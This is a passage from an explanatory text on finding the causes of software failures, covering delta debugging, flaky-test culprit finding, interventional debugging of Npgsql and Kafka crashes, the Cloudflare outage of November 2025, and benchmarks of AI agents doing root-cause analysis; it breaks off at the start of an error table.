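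In practice, combinations of changes that can't be tested cause the most trouble. One change may use a function that another adds, so the program won't compile with the first alone. When a combination can't be tested, Zeller's extended algorithm splits the suspected changes into smaller groups. It tries adding a single group to the old release and leaving a single group out of the new one. The resulting versions differ little from a release that compiles, so they are more likely to give a usable result, but smaller groups mean more tests.

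### 178,000 changed lines

The two GDB releases differed by 178,000 lines, which Zeller's program grouped into 8,721 changes. Rebuilding GDB took about six minutes on a late-1990s PC, so trying the changes one by one would have taken 37 days.

Most of the first 457 tests gave no usable result, because many combinations of changes did not compile. Test 458 failed with a group of only 36 changes, and 12 more tests found the culprit. The search took 48 hours. If every combination had compiled, delta debugging would have found a single culprit in fewer than 30 tests.

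In a second search, Zeller grouped changes that affected the same directory or file, or used the same names, because such changes are likely to depend on each other. When a combination didn't compile, his program read the error messages and added the changes that seemed to be missing. This search took 289 tests and 20 hours and ended at the same line.

### The trigger and the defect

That line changed the wording of a GDB message. DDD got a program's arguments by sending GDB a command and reading the English sentence it returned. In release 4.16, the sentence began "Arguments to give program". Release 4.17 improved the grammar by changing this to "Argument list to give program", and DDD no longer recognised it.

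The failure needed both the new sentence and DDD's reliance on the old one, so each was a cause. Zeller first restored the old wording, and the developers of DDD later made it accept the new one. Either change alone was enough to fix the failure. Test runs could not show which program was at fault, because that depends on whether anyone had promised to keep the wording fixed. Zeller's 2003 paper defines an error as a departure from what is correct, and adds that without a formal specification "there are no errors, only surprises". An automatic search can find a cause, but someone still has to decide what needs correcting.

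Sometimes the change that triggers a failure is also the mistake. DDD 3.1.2 crashed if a user started it with the name of a file that didn't exist, whereas 3.1.1 had only shown an error message. This time the changes were dated, and Zeller used the dates to find the change responsible among 344 in 12 tests and 58 minutes. With the changes in random order, it took 31 tests. In the faulty change, a programmer had replaced a simple lookup with a call to a part of DDD that the program hadn't set up yet.

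In other cases a new change exposes an old mistake. In Zeller's account, a mistake causes a failure only if the program runs the faulty code, that code puts a wrong value into memory, and that value affects something the user can see. A mistake can therefore go unnoticed for years. Suppose that an old routine has room for 100 names, and someone adds the 101st. The program crashes, and a search through recent changes correctly finds that adding the name caused the crash. Removing the name would stop the crash only until someone added another, so the routine needs correcting. The result of a bisection is therefore a good place to start reading the code, but it doesn't show that whoever made the change is to blame.

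### Shrinking the Mozilla crash report

A working run and a failing run can also differ in what the user did. In July 1999, the Mozilla web browser project's bug database held more than 370 reports that nobody had simplified. Volunteers who simplified 20 of them could earn a T-shirt signed by the engineers. Hildebrandt and Zeller automated this work in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input* (2000), and *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) gives the full account.

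The Mozilla example came from a user whose browser crashed after he printed a particular web page twice, with certain margins and a certain file name. The version of delta debugging used here cuts the failing input into pieces. It tries each piece alone, and then everything except that piece. Whenever a smaller input still crashes the browser, the search continues with that input. If none does, it cuts the pieces in half and tries again. It stops when removing any single remaining piece would prevent the crash.

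A recording of the crash contained 95 user actions, such as key presses and mouse movements. After 82 tests, three were left: pressing Alt and P to open the print window, pressing the mouse button on "Print", and releasing it. The margins and file name were irrelevant. The web page had 896 lines, and 57 tests reduced it to one. All 139 tests took 35 minutes. The search then cut the remaining line down to the tag `<SELECT>`, which creates a list of options. Printing a list crashed the browser. The tag is legitimate, so it was only the trigger. The engineers still had to find the defect in Mozilla's code, but they could start from one tag instead of 896 lines.

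The result may not be the smallest input that causes the crash. If a file contains an unnecessary pair of brackets, removing either bracket alone may make it invalid, so both stay. Guaranteeing the smallest input could mean trying every combination of actions, and 95 actions have about $4\times10^{28}$ combinations.

A shortened input can also cause a different failure from the original one. Zeller and Hildebrandt fed 1,000 random characters to nroff, a program that formats text, and it crashed. The search reduced the input to two characters. When they counted only crashes at the same point in the code as the original crash, 60 characters remained, so the two-character input had evidently triggered a different fault. That may help someone looking for any fault, but it would mislead someone trying to explain the first crash.

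The pieces can also be settings. A version of the compiler GCC crashed on a short program when optimisation was on, but not if the user also selected all 31 options that modify optimisation. Seven tests found one option that prevented the crash by itself, and seven more found another. Developers of AI products remove parts of a prompt for a similar reason, and they call this ablation.

### Searching places instead of versions

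A new compiler optimisation may affect thousands of places in a program and go wrong at only one. The compiler applies the optimisation everywhere at once, so there is no sequence of versions to bisect. As of 2026, the programming language Go still includes code for searching such places to find the one that fails.

The compiler first gives each place an ID, usually by **hashing** its file name and line number, which turns them into a number that looks random but is the same every time. A separate tool can then switch the optimisation on only where the ID, written in binary, ends in 0, which is about half of the places. If the program fails, the tool can try only the IDs that end in 00, and so on. Narrowing ten thousand places down to one takes about 14 halvings. Numbering the places in order would also work, but the numbers could change if the compiler processed the files in a different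 order.

The search may again find a trigger instead of a defect. The optimisation may be correct, and the program may fail because its code at that line relies on behaviour the language does not guarantee.

### Searching with an unreliable test

Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Running a flaky test several times at each step makes bisection more reliable but slower. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that Google uses instead. Google doesn't run every test after every change, so when a test fails, often any of several changes could have caused it.

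The method gives each change a probability of being the culprit and updates it after every run. It assumes that a broken version always fails the test, while a working version fails with probability f. If a version passes, the culprit must be a later change, so the method sets the probability of the change that produced that version, and of every earlier change, to zero. If the version fails, the method multiplies the probability of each later change by f, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

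Suppose four changes are equally suspect and f is 0.1. The test fails on the version after change 2. The probability of being the culprit rises from 25% to about 45% for each of changes 1 and 2, and falls to about 5% for each of changes 3 and 4. Ordinary bisection would have discarded changes 3 and 4. If a second run on the same version passes, the first failure must have been false, so changes 1 and 2 drop to zero and changes 3 and 4 rise to 50% each.

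The full method also allows for the possibility that no change caused the failure and the original failure was false. It can start by assigning some changes a higher probability than others, such as those in files closely connected to the test. It then chooses a version that splits the remaining probability roughly in half.

Henderson and colleagues compared the methods on 13,600 test failures at Google. About 40% of these had no culprit. When there was one, plain bisection found it 96.1% of the time and the new method 97.5%. The new method's advantage was much larger when there was no culprit, and it also needed slightly fewer runs in those cases. However, the sample may have favoured the new method, because the cases came from conclusions that Google's existing version of it had already reached and a separate program had checked.

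Some tests are flaky before the change and fail more often after it, so a passing run can't clear any change completely. *Git Bayesect* (2026) presents a tool for such cases. Suppose one of four changes raised a test's failure rate from 20% to 80%, and each change starts with a 25% probability of being the culprit. If the test fails on the version after change 2, the probability rises to 40% each for changes 1 and 2 and falls to 10% each for changes 3 and 4. The user doesn't need to know the two failure rates, because the tool estimates them during the search. But it assumes that the failure rate changed only once and that one run's result doesn't affect the next.

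## Intermittent crashes in Npgsql and Kafka: separating causes from symptoms

Some programs crash in one run and work in the next, with the same code and the same input. Bisection may find the change that introduced the fault, but it doesn't show what happens during the runs that crash. The cause is often timing, because large programs do several things at once in separate **threads**, which share memory. The operating system keeps switching between threads, and a mistake may matter only when two of them reach the same data in a particular order. Tools that record every step slow the program, which changes the timing and can make the crash rarer.

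Npgsql, a library that connects programs written for Microsoft's .NET platform to PostgreSQL databases, had a fault that sometimes crashed an application when it opened a new connection. In *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging*, Fariha, Nath and Meliou (2020) used this crash, which a user had reported, to test a method that starts from correlations and then intervenes to find out which are causal.

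### Scoring events by precision and recall

The correlations come from **statistical debugging**, which compares light logs of many good and failed runs. The logs show whether each of a long list of **predicates** was true in a given run. A predicate is a yes-or-no fact about one run, such as "this method returned null". Two scores measure how well a predicate P matches the failures:

$$\text{precision}(P)=\frac{\text{failed runs where } P \text{ is true}}{\text{all runs where } P \text{ is true}}$$

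$$\text{recall}(P)=\frac{\text{failed runs where } P \text{ is true}}{\text{all failed runs}}$$

Precision is low if P often occurs without a failure, and recall is low if failures often occur without P. Here are some invented predicates for 50 failed and 50 good runs:

| Predicate | Failed runs | Good runs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program started | 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A query was slow | 40 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
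| A rare warning appeared | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Two threads used a variable at once | 50 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A method threw an exception | 50 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A counter had the wrong value | 50 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

(An exception is an error signal that stops a program unless some part of the program handles it.)

The last three predicates have perfect scores. Suppose the clash between the threads causes the exception, which causes the crash, and the clash also corrupts the counter, which nothing else uses. Correcting the counter would then not prevent the crash, even though its scores are as good as those of the real causes.

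More runs wouldn't separate the three predicates. A predicate that was true at random in half of all runs would match all 100 outcomes about once in $10^{30}$ attempts, so chance isn't a serious explanation for any of the three. The counter is connected to the crash through a common cause.

Fariha and colleagues logged 50 good and 50 failed runs of one of Npgsql's own tests and found 14 predicates with perfect scores, but only three of them caused the crash.

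### Repairing a run while it happens

Their method, **Adaptive Interventional Debugging** (AID), keeps only the perfect predicates and draws an arrow from one to another if the first came earlier in every log that contains both. A cause can't come after its effect, so the diagram includes every true causal link between these predicates, along with many false ones.

Suppose method A calls method B and waits for it to finish. If both are slow, B may have delayed A, so their end times should be used to decide which problem came first. If both started late, A may have delayed B, so their start times should be used instead.

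AID then runs the program again and forces chosen predicates to the values they have in good runs:

| What happens in failed runs | Repair |
|---|---|
| Two threads use the same data at once | Add a lock, so that one waits for the other |
| A method throws an exception | Catch the exception |
| A method finishes too quickly | Add a delay |
| A method takes too long | Return early with the value from good runs |
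| A method returns a wrong value | Return the value from good runs |

If the crash continues after a repair, that predicate wasn't necessary for the crash. Repairing predicates one at a time would take 14 rounds for Npgsql. **Group testing** saves rounds by repairing several together. If the crash continues, that one round rules out the whole group. If it stops, the group contains at least one cause, and the search splits the group. As in bisection, finding one cause among $N$ predicates takes about $\log_2 N$ rounds, so finding $D$ causes takes at most about $D\log_2 N$ rounds, or about 11 for three causes among 14 predicates.

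Ordinary group testing treats the predicates as unrelated, so it chooses groups at random and learns only about the ones it repairs. AID uses the time order to choose groups, and can also discard predicates it hasn't repaired. Fariha and colleagues illustrate this with 11 predicates, of which 1, 2 and 11 form the true chain leading to the crash:

| Round | Repaired | Crash | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
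| 1 | 4, 5, 6 | Continues | Discard 4, 5 and 6 |
| 2 | 8, 9 | Continues | Discard 8 and 9 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | Stops | The group contains a cause |
| 4 | 1, 2 | Stops | The smaller group contains a cause |
| 5 | 1 | Stops | 1 is a cause |
| 6 | 2 | Stops | 2 is a cause; discard 7 |
| 7 | 3 | Continues | Discard 3 and 10 |
| 8 | 11 | Stops | 11 is a cause |

In round 6, predicate 7 still occurred although the program didn't crash, so predicate 7 isn't enough to cause the crash. In round 7, predicate 10 disappeared and the program crashed anyway, so the crash can happen without it. AID doesn't apply this reasoning to predicates that come before the repaired one. Catching an exception can prevent a crash even though the threads still clash, but that doesn't rule out the clash as a cause, because the repair blocked its effect.

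Rounds 1 and 2 removed whole branches of the diagram. Fariha and colleagues assume that a single chain leads from the root cause to the crash, so wherever the diagram splits, at most one branch can matter. If it splits J times into at most T branches, and no path has more than M predicates, AID needs at most

$$J\log_2 T + D\log_2 M$$

rounds, compared with $D\log_2 T + D\log_2 M$ for ordinary group testing. Removing branches therefore improves this guarantee only if there are fewer splits than causes.

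Each round consists of several runs, because an intermittent crash may not appear in any single run. One crash is enough to discard the repaired predicates, but confirming a cause takes many runs. If a program normally crashes in 5% of its runs, it still has a 1% chance of completing 90 runs without a crash after a useless repair.

### The Npgsql and Kafka crashes

For Npgsql, three rounds eliminated eight of the 14 predicates, and two more rounds settled the other six. Two threads were using the same array index, a number giving a position in a list. One thread increased the index while the other was reading it, which programmers call a **data race**. The second thread then looked beyond the end of the list, which threw an exception that the application didn't handle. This explanation matched that of the developer who had reported the bug.

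The second crash came from an application built on Apache Kafka, a system for passing messages between programs. Again using 50 good and 50 failed runs, Fariha and colleagues found 72 perfect predicates. The time order alone ruled out 30 of them, because no path led from them to the crash. The researchers found the root cause after seven rounds of repairs, and the rest of a chain of five predicates after ten more. The main thread had created an object for receiving messages and started a second thread that used it. When the second thread ran slowly, the main thread shut the object down too early, and the second thread crashed the program by trying to use it.

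Speeding up the second thread would prevent this crash, but a lasting fix would make the main thread wait. As with GDB's reworded message, an intervention can show what triggered a failure without identifying which part of the program is wrong.

Fariha and colleagues tested four more applications, three of them internal Microsoft systems:

| Application | Perfect predicates | Causal | AID rounds | Group testing, worst case |
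|---|---|---|---|---|
| Npgsql | 14 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Kafka | 72 | 5 | 17 | 33 |
| Azure Cosmos DB | 64 | 7 | 15 | 42 |
| Data centre network | 24 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Build and test platform | 25 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| Health reporting | 93 | 10 | 40 | 70 |

AID classified only 29 of the 292 perfect predicates as causal, about one in ten. The Microsoft cases are the most persuasive because parts of those systems had been failing for months without their developers finding the exact cause. The developers confirmed AID's explanations, one of which was that two components picked the same random number.

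The last two columns can't be compared fairly, because one gives the rounds AID took and the other gives the most that group testing could need. A simulation compared the methods on equal terms, using artificial programs with up to 284 predicates. In the hardest case, AID took 52 rounds and group testing took 217. AID also needed fewer rounds on average.

### What AID assumes

AID assumes that each failure has a single root cause that one predicate can describe. Fariha and colleagues cite a study of real timing bugs in which 96% involved no more than two threads. This is good evidence that one predicate can describe a typical bug, but not that a failing program has only one bug. Fariha and colleagues suggest grouping crashes by where and how they occur, then treating each group as a separate problem.

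Sometimes one cause produces many failures. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) examined 810 unreliable tests from 24 Java projects and found that 75% belonged to clusters of tests that tended to fail together, averaging 13.5 tests each. The paper attributes these clusters to shared root causes. Failing together is only a correlation, but it gives developers a reason to look for one fix for a whole cluster.

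Repairs must also have no side effects. Suppose a method for updating a salary fails and returns an error. Forcing it to return "OK" doesn't update the salary, so another part of the program may crash, and AID would wrongly rule out the failed update as the cause. This breaks the rule that an intervention must affect the outcome only through the factor it sets. AID therefore changes return values only in methods that developers have marked as safe, such as one that just looks up an average salary. It drops any predicate it can't safely repair, even if that predicate is the root cause.

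Finally, AID can find the root cause only if it is among the recorded predicates. If nobody had logged the data race in Npgsql, AID could only have found a later step in the chain, such as the exception. Many causes lie outside the program. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) studied 86 unreliable tests that exercise whole applications. The test code and the log were enough to identify a cause for only 36 of them (42%). The causes it describes include a slow price feed, an unavailable website and an undefined network port, none of which were visible in the test code.

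### When either of two causes is enough

In AID, something is a cause if the crash wouldn't have happened without it. This counterfactual test fails when two causes are present and either alone would produce the crash.

Suppose that a program crashes if either of two threads loads its settings late. On a busy computer both threads are late, but the log doesn't record how busy the computer is. Every failed run then has two late threads, and every good run has none:

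| Repair | Crash |
|---|---|
| Thread 1 on time | Continues, because thread 2 is late |
| Thread 2 on time | Continues, because thread 1 is late |
| Both on time | Stops |

AID might repair both threads first and correctly identify that the pair contains a cause. It would then repair each thread separately and discard both because the crash continued each time.

If the threads were late independently, AID would fail sooner. Some crashes would involve only thread 1 and others only thread 2, so neither predicate would have perfect recall, and AID would drop both before making any repairs. Programmers can avoid this by recording "thread 1 or thread 2 was late" as a single predicate, but only if they already suspect that either delay can cause the crash.

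The opposite experiment, delaying either thread in a good run, would expose both causes, because each delay is enough to crash the program. In *Experimental Program Analysis*, Ruthruff, Elbaum and Rothermel (2005) describe an earlier tool, HOWCOME, that works in this direction by copying values from a failed run into a working one. They treat debugging as a controlled experiment and list among the threats to its validity that more than one fault may influence the chain HOWCOME reports.

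Another solution is to measure how much each factor contributes. *Causality-Based Fault Localization* (Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of **responsibility** from the theory of causation. A factor's responsibility is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest set of factors that includes it and changes the outcome only when all of them change together. A sole cause scores 1, each late thread scores ½, and a factor that belongs to no such set scores 0. The definition also covers a fault that would have crashed the program if another hadn't crashed it first.

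Checking every set is impossible in a large program, because n factors have $2^n$ combinations. Navaratnarajah and colleagues therefore estimate responsibility from a sample of small changes to the code. They tested their tool, SoftRex, on 827 bugs from Defects4J, a public collection of real Java bugs with known fixes. SoftRex ranked the faulty code first for 103 bugs, compared with 89 for the best of eight existing scoring formulas.

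We can learn little about redundant causes from this result, because the test changed only one line of code at a time. SoftRex's lead over its rival also came entirely from one project, a JavaScript compiler called Closure, where SoftRex ranked 14 bugs first and its rival ranked none first. Across the other 16 projects, both tools ranked 89 bugs first. Ranking by responsibility alone put only 50 bugs in first place. The rest of the improvement came from penalising changes that broke working tests and from favouring changes that altered the code's meaning less.

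### Adjusting for confounding without intervening

AID has to run the program again with repairs in place. When only the logs are available, programmers can try to adjust for confounding, as epidemiologists do. Siebert (2022), in *Applications of statistical causal inference in software engineering*, gives the standard formula for the effect of setting T to t when C is a common cause of T and the outcome Y:

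$$P(Y\mid do(T=t))=\sum_c P(Y\mid T=t,\,C=c)\,P(C=c)$$

This is the same adjustment as in the supplement example, with runs in place of people.

Confounding is common in programs because earlier decisions determine which later lines run. In one Closure bug, a condition used "less than" where it needed "less than or equal to", so some error messages didn't mark the position of the mistake. That condition caused the failures and also controlled whether the lines after it ran, so those lines looked suspicious even though they were correct.

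Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski (2021), in *Improving Fault Localization by Integrating Value and Predicate Based Causal Inference Techniques*, tested their method, UniVal, on this bug. For each condition or variable, UniVal trains a model to predict whether a run would have failed with a different value for that item, adjusting for the values that directly determined it. Two widely used correlational scores ranked the faulty condition 17th, tied with 23 other items. UniVal ranked it fifth and ranked a later, correct condition 18th. When the researchers stopped adjusting the correct condition's score for the faulty one, the correct condition rose to 14th and the faulty one fell to 16th.

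On average across 800 faulty program versions, a programmer following UniVal's ranking would examine 10% of the candidates before reaching the fault, compared with 17% for Ochiai, one of the correlational scores. However, the researchers recorded data only from the classes (sections of a Java program) that contained the faults. A programmer wouldn't know in advance which classes those were.

Küçük and colleagues object that AID doesn't adjust for confounding, but it doesn't need to when its repairs are clean, because a repair sets a predicate from outside and so breaks its connection with any common cause. Adjustment also can't separate the data race from the exception. That would require some runs with one and not the other, and the logs of perfect predicates contain none, so AID creates them by intervening. Statisticians call this requirement **positivity**, meaning that each group the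 analysis compares must include both treated and untreated cases.

*Applications of Causality and Causal Inference in Software Engineering* (Chadbourne and Eisty, 2023) reviews 45 papers. Locating faults was their most common use of causal reasoning, but most of the work relied on informal causal diagrams instead of interventions or strict statistics. *Applications of Causality in Software Testing* (Ma and Eisty, 2026) reviews 27 studies and still lists untested assumptions among the field's main problems.

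Some crashes are so hard to reproduce that there are no failed runs to log. For such cases, *ConFL* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to suggest the location of a timing bug from the written bug report alone. The suggestion is a hypothesis that a programmer still has to test.

### Causal Testing

Johnson, Brun and Meliou (2020), in *Causal Testing*, intervene on a program's input instead of on events during the run. Their tool, Holmes, starts with a failing test, makes many small changes to its input, and shows the programmer the passing inputs most similar to the failing one. Delta debugging, by contrast, shortens the failing input.

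In one example, a program can't read the hexadecimal number 0Xfade but can read 0xfade. The only difference is the capital X, which suggests that the program checks for the prefix 0x but not for 0X, which is also valid.

Holmes changes a test's input but keeps its expected answer, so a wrong answer can pass. Suppose a faulty program adds 1 to every sum. A test that expects 2 + 3 to equal 5 fails because the program returns 6. If Holmes changes the input to 2 + 2, the program returns 5 and the test passes, although the correct answer is 4.

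Johnson and colleagues examined 330 real defects from Defects4J but could judge only 139, because the others required too much knowledge of the projects. Causal Testing applied to 99 of the 139 (71%), and they thought it would help developers find the root cause in 76 of those 99 (77%). Those 76 are 55% of the defects they could judge and 23% of all those they examined.

They also ran a trial with 37 developers, nearly all of them students. Each worked on six defects, three with Holmes and three without, in random order.

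| | Without Holmes | With Holmes |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the cause | 88 of 110 (80%) | 96 of 112 (86%) |
| Correct repairs among those attempted | 80 of 86 (93%) | 80 of 83 (96%) |

Chance could easily explain the rise from 80% to 86% (p = 0.17). Johnson and colleagues interpret this p-value as an 83% probability that the two sets of results differ, but a p-value doesn't give that probability. If we treat the answers as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about four percentage points worse with Holmes to 16 points better.

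Twenty of the 37 participants rated the similar passing tests "very useful". But on five of the six defects, successful repairs took longer on average with Holmes than without it.

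## The Cloudflare outage of November 2025: diagnosing a live system

Npgsql's developers could make their program crash as often as they liked while they looked for the cause. Engineers diagnosing a live system may see only one failure, and they have to work while customers wait. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare took thousands of websites and apps fully or partly offline, including ChatGPT, X and Spotify. Cloudflare's computers sit between websites and their visitors, speeding up pages and blocking attacks. At first, its engineers thought they were under attack.

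### From a permission change to a crash

Cloudflare's chief executive published a detailed account, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), within a day. According to the account, the fault was in a service that estimates whether a person or a bot sent each request to a website. A machine-learning model makes the estimate from about 60 traits of the request, called features. A database query produces a new file of features every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to all its machines so they can keep up with new kinds of bot.

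The failure had four steps:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began changing the database's permissions so that accounts could see details of some underlying tables. This was part of a project to improve security and reliability.
2. The query that built the file asked for the columns of a table by the table's name, without specifying a database. It now found the table in two databases and returned duplicate rows.
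3. The program that used the file had set aside memory for at most 200 features, and the new file contained more.
4. The code that checked the limit returned an error. The code that had called it couldn't handle an error, so the program crashed and visitors saw an error page.

Prince writes that the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives only 120, so the number of features must have more than tripled to pass the limit. He also gives two times for the first errors, 11:20 and 11:28. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything was working by 17:06.

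Cloudflare was also moving customers to a new version of its proxy, the program that handles requests. Only the new version crashed. The old one gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also turned away many people.

### Why it looked like an attack

The network kept recovering and then failing again, which is unusual for an internal error. Engineers were gradually changing permissions across the database cluster, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on a part that already had the new permissions. If half the cluster had them and the query ran on a random part each time, half the files would be bad, and each new file would have a 50% chance of switching the network between working and failing. Once the whole cluster had the new permissions, every file was bad and the recoveries stopped.

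Cloudflare's status page, where customers check for problems, also went down. Another company hosts the page, and it doesn't depend on Cloudflare's network, so some engineers suspected that an attacker was targeting both the page and the network. Engineers wondered in their internal chat whether this was another in a recent series of large attacks that flooded networks with traffic. Prince reports that the status page's failure was a coincidence.

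It was a persuasive coincidence. Suppose an engineer initially gives an attack a 10% chance. She thinks one attacker in five would also take down the status page, and she knows that the page is down 0.1% of the time for unrelated reasons. When she learns that it is down, she should raise her estimate to

$$\frac{0.1\times0.2}{0.1\times0.2+0.9\times0.001}\approx 96\%$$

The 0.1% is the weak point in this calculation because it describes an ordinary day. During an outage, many customers open the status page at once, which might overload it. If the page had a 5% chance of failing in an outage without an attack, the estimate would be only 31%. Prince doesn't explain why the page failed, so a rush of visitors may have had nothing to do with it. Large companies also run so many systems that some unrelated one is often broken, much as searching enough pairs of variables turns up a strong correlation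 by chance.

### What could have told the explanations apart

Both explanations predicted errors, so more errors were no help in choosing between them. Engineers needed observations on which the two disagreed:

| Observation | Flood of hostile traffic | Bad file |
|---|---|---|
| Network paths to Cloudflare | Probably congested | Clear |
| Times of failure and recovery | Whenever the attacker starts or stops | In step with the five-minute files |
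| Customers affected | No reason to favour users of bot scoring | Mainly users of bot scoring |
| Old version of the proxy | Probably strained too | Wrong scores but no errors |

Some of this evidence was visible from outside Cloudflare. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by the network monitoring company ThousandEyes, reports that network paths to Cloudflare were clear, without unusual delays or lost data, but Cloudflare's servers returned errors. Failures also seemed concentrated among websites that used bot scoring. Clear paths are evidence against a simple flood of traffic, but an attacker can also overload servers with fewer, more demanding requests.

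The timing might have been more decisive. Suppose engineers had recorded six switches between working and failing, each within 15 seconds of a new file going out. That 30-second window covers a tenth of each five-minute cycle, so an attack that started and stopped at arbitrary times would have a one-in-a-million chance of matching it six times in a row. The match would still not identify the file as the cause, because other jobs might run on the same schedule, but it would leave only a few possible causes.

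Cloudflare's debugging systems automatically add information to unexpected errors, and there were now so many errors that this used a lot of processing power and slowed responses. These symptoms could easily have misled the engineers, because attacks also tend to make machines slow and busy.

In *Cloudflare takes down half the internet*, Gergely Orosz thinks engineers could have saved an hour or two if the code had logged the error it returned and an alert had warned them when such errors became common. His estimate is a guess, but a specific message about too many features would have led them straight to the file.

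### The bypass and the old file

From 11:32, engineers focused on Workers KV, a data store that other Cloudflare services rely on, because its poor responses seemed to be the first symptom. They tried rerouting traffic and limiting accounts, but the problem continued. Their failure to fix it this way was weak evidence against an overload, since either measure might have relieved one.

At 13:05 Cloudflare's engineers switched Workers KV and a login service from the current proxy to an earlier version, and errors fell. This showed that the trouble in those services came through the proxy and not from Workers KV itself. It couldn't show what was wrong with the proxy, because the switch might have helped just as much if the proxy had been under attack. The switch also didn't remove the cause, since the earlier version received the same bad file but was less affected by it.

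By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the file was the trigger. At 14:24 they stopped producing new files and tested an old one, and the system recovered. This recovery was much stronger evidence because they had changed the suspected cause directly. A recovery earlier in the day would have meant little, since a good file might have arrived anyway, but stopping the new files ruled that out. The full repair also included restarting the proxy, so a stricter test would have restarted a second group of machines with the bad file still in place.

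The test didn't show why the file was too large. Prince traces the file's size to the permission change by explaining what the query returned before and after it. His explanation is convincing, but he doesn't describe anyone reversing the change to check.

Recovery also brought a new failure. From 14:40 to 15:30, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the dashboard that customers use to manage their accounts. Anyone judging the repair by the dashboard alone might have concluded that restoring the old file hadn't worked.

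### Was there a root cause?

Readers of Prince's account don't agree on what to call the root cause. Orosz names the spread of the configuration file, and ThousandEyes names a failure in the bot management component. Prince himself says that the permission change "triggered" the outage. Some engineers object to the whole idea of a root cause, because complex systems tend to fail through several weaknesses at once. The Cloudflare chain supports them, since correcting any of its links would have prevented the crash:

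| Link | A correction that would have prevented the crash |
|---|---|
| Permission change | Leave the permissions as they were |
| Unfiltered query | Ask for columns from one database only |
| Fixed limit of 200 | Set aside memory for more features |
| Unhandled error | Keep using the previous file |

The measure of responsibility from the previous section doesn't rank the links either, because each gets the full score of 1.

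A common solution is to choose the earliest link that someone could have corrected. *HPFA* (2026), a paper on finding mistakes in the reasoning of AI models, uses a similar definition and treats later repairable steps as consequences of the first. At Cloudflare, the earliest event was the permission change at 11:05, but the query, the limit and the code that couldn't handle an error were already in place, so the earliest flaw was one of those. Reversing the permission change would also have been a poor long-term repair, because it would have undone a useful security improvement and left the query to break the next time someone made a similar change.

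Defenders of the term can reply that engineers still have to decide what to repair, and that looking for a root cause stops them from settling for the last symptom. Restarting the crashed machines, for example, would not have helped while bad files kept arriving. But this reply has limits, because none of the repairs Cloudflare planned concerns the permission change. The company said it would check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users, which would catch an oversized file whatever had produced it. It also planned to add more switches for turning features off everywhere, review how every part of the proxy handles errors, and stop error reports from using up its machines' resources.

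Searching for a root cause is useful, then, if it means looking for the repairs that would prevent the most future failures. There may be several such repairs, and the links they fix are no more truly causes than the other links in the chain.

### AI agents and root causes

The dispute matters less when researchers break a system on purpose, because they know what they broke. Many tests of AI agents (language models that can run commands and choose what to look at next) work this way. The agent receives the system's logs (messages from programs), metrics (measurements such as processor use) and usually traces (records of which service called which), and has to identify what went wrong.

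In *OpenRCA*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 335 failures from a telecom database, a bank and an online market, along with over 68 GB of data. They defined a root cause as a component, a start time and a reason. Each question asked for one or more of these, and an answer counted as correct only if every part was right. The best model, Claude 3.5, solved 11.34% of the cases using an agent designed for the task.

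Results have improved a great deal since then, though the scores depend heavily on what each test demands:

| Test | Failures | Required answer | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA, 2025 | 335 | Any of component, time and reason, as asked | 11% |
| OpenRCA, August 2026 | From the same set | The same elements | 46% |
| ITBench-AA, November 2026 | 59 | Every cause, with a penalty for false ones | 56% |
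| RCAtlas, October 2026 | 90 | The faulty component | 89% |

Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report the 46% in *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, where they gave the questions to general coding agents. GPT-5.5 scored 45% with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 32% with the agent Xu and colleagues designed. Better models therefore seem to explain much of the progress since 2025, and a better agent seems to explain some of the rest.

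ITBench-AA tests whether models can find the causes of faults in Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. According to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026), a model scores zero if it misses any cause. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its answers that are correct, so naming one real cause and one component that wasn't a cause scores 50%. The best score in May was 47%. In the latest results, from Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, GPT-5.6 Sol is first with 56.2%, just ahead of Step 5 Preview with 55.6%.

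*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure, using 90 failures from eight public collections. GPT-6.1 Sol, working through Codex, ranked the faulty component first in 80 of them (89%). Each failure cost about 26 cents and took just under five minutes to diagnose. The best method without a language model did so in 35. Bi and colleagues couldn't afford to test some of the strongest models, so a higher figure may be possible.

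This test doesn't show that an agent could have diagnosed the Cloudflare outage in five minutes, because the agents knew when the failure had occurred and had a list of possible culprits. Bi and colleagues had also left out cases with no sign of the fault in the data and cases with several faults, so a coincidence like the status page could hardly arise. Some collections of test cases are easy for another reason. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) found that in most cases in existing collections, the faulty service also had the most prominent symptoms, so a simple correlation was enough to find it.

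### How the agents go wrong

In one of Bi and colleagues' cases, an online shop's cart service produced a surge of errors because it could no longer reach the inventory service. The fault was in the inventory service, which produced no errors, but its requests fell from about 1,450 a minute to none. Two agents that followed fixed procedures wrongly identified the cart service as the cause. One never read the logs, and the other checked only the calls that services received, so it couldn't detect a service that had stopped receiving any. A statistical method that looked for rising metrics ranked the inventory service's request count second to last out of 373. Agents that could choose their own searches found log messages about refused connections and correctly identified the inventory service.

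In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes in a larger sample. They classified the errors in one agent's wrong diagnoses, 50 made with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 104 with Qwen 3.5 Plus. A diagnosis could contain several errors.

| Error | Sonnet | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
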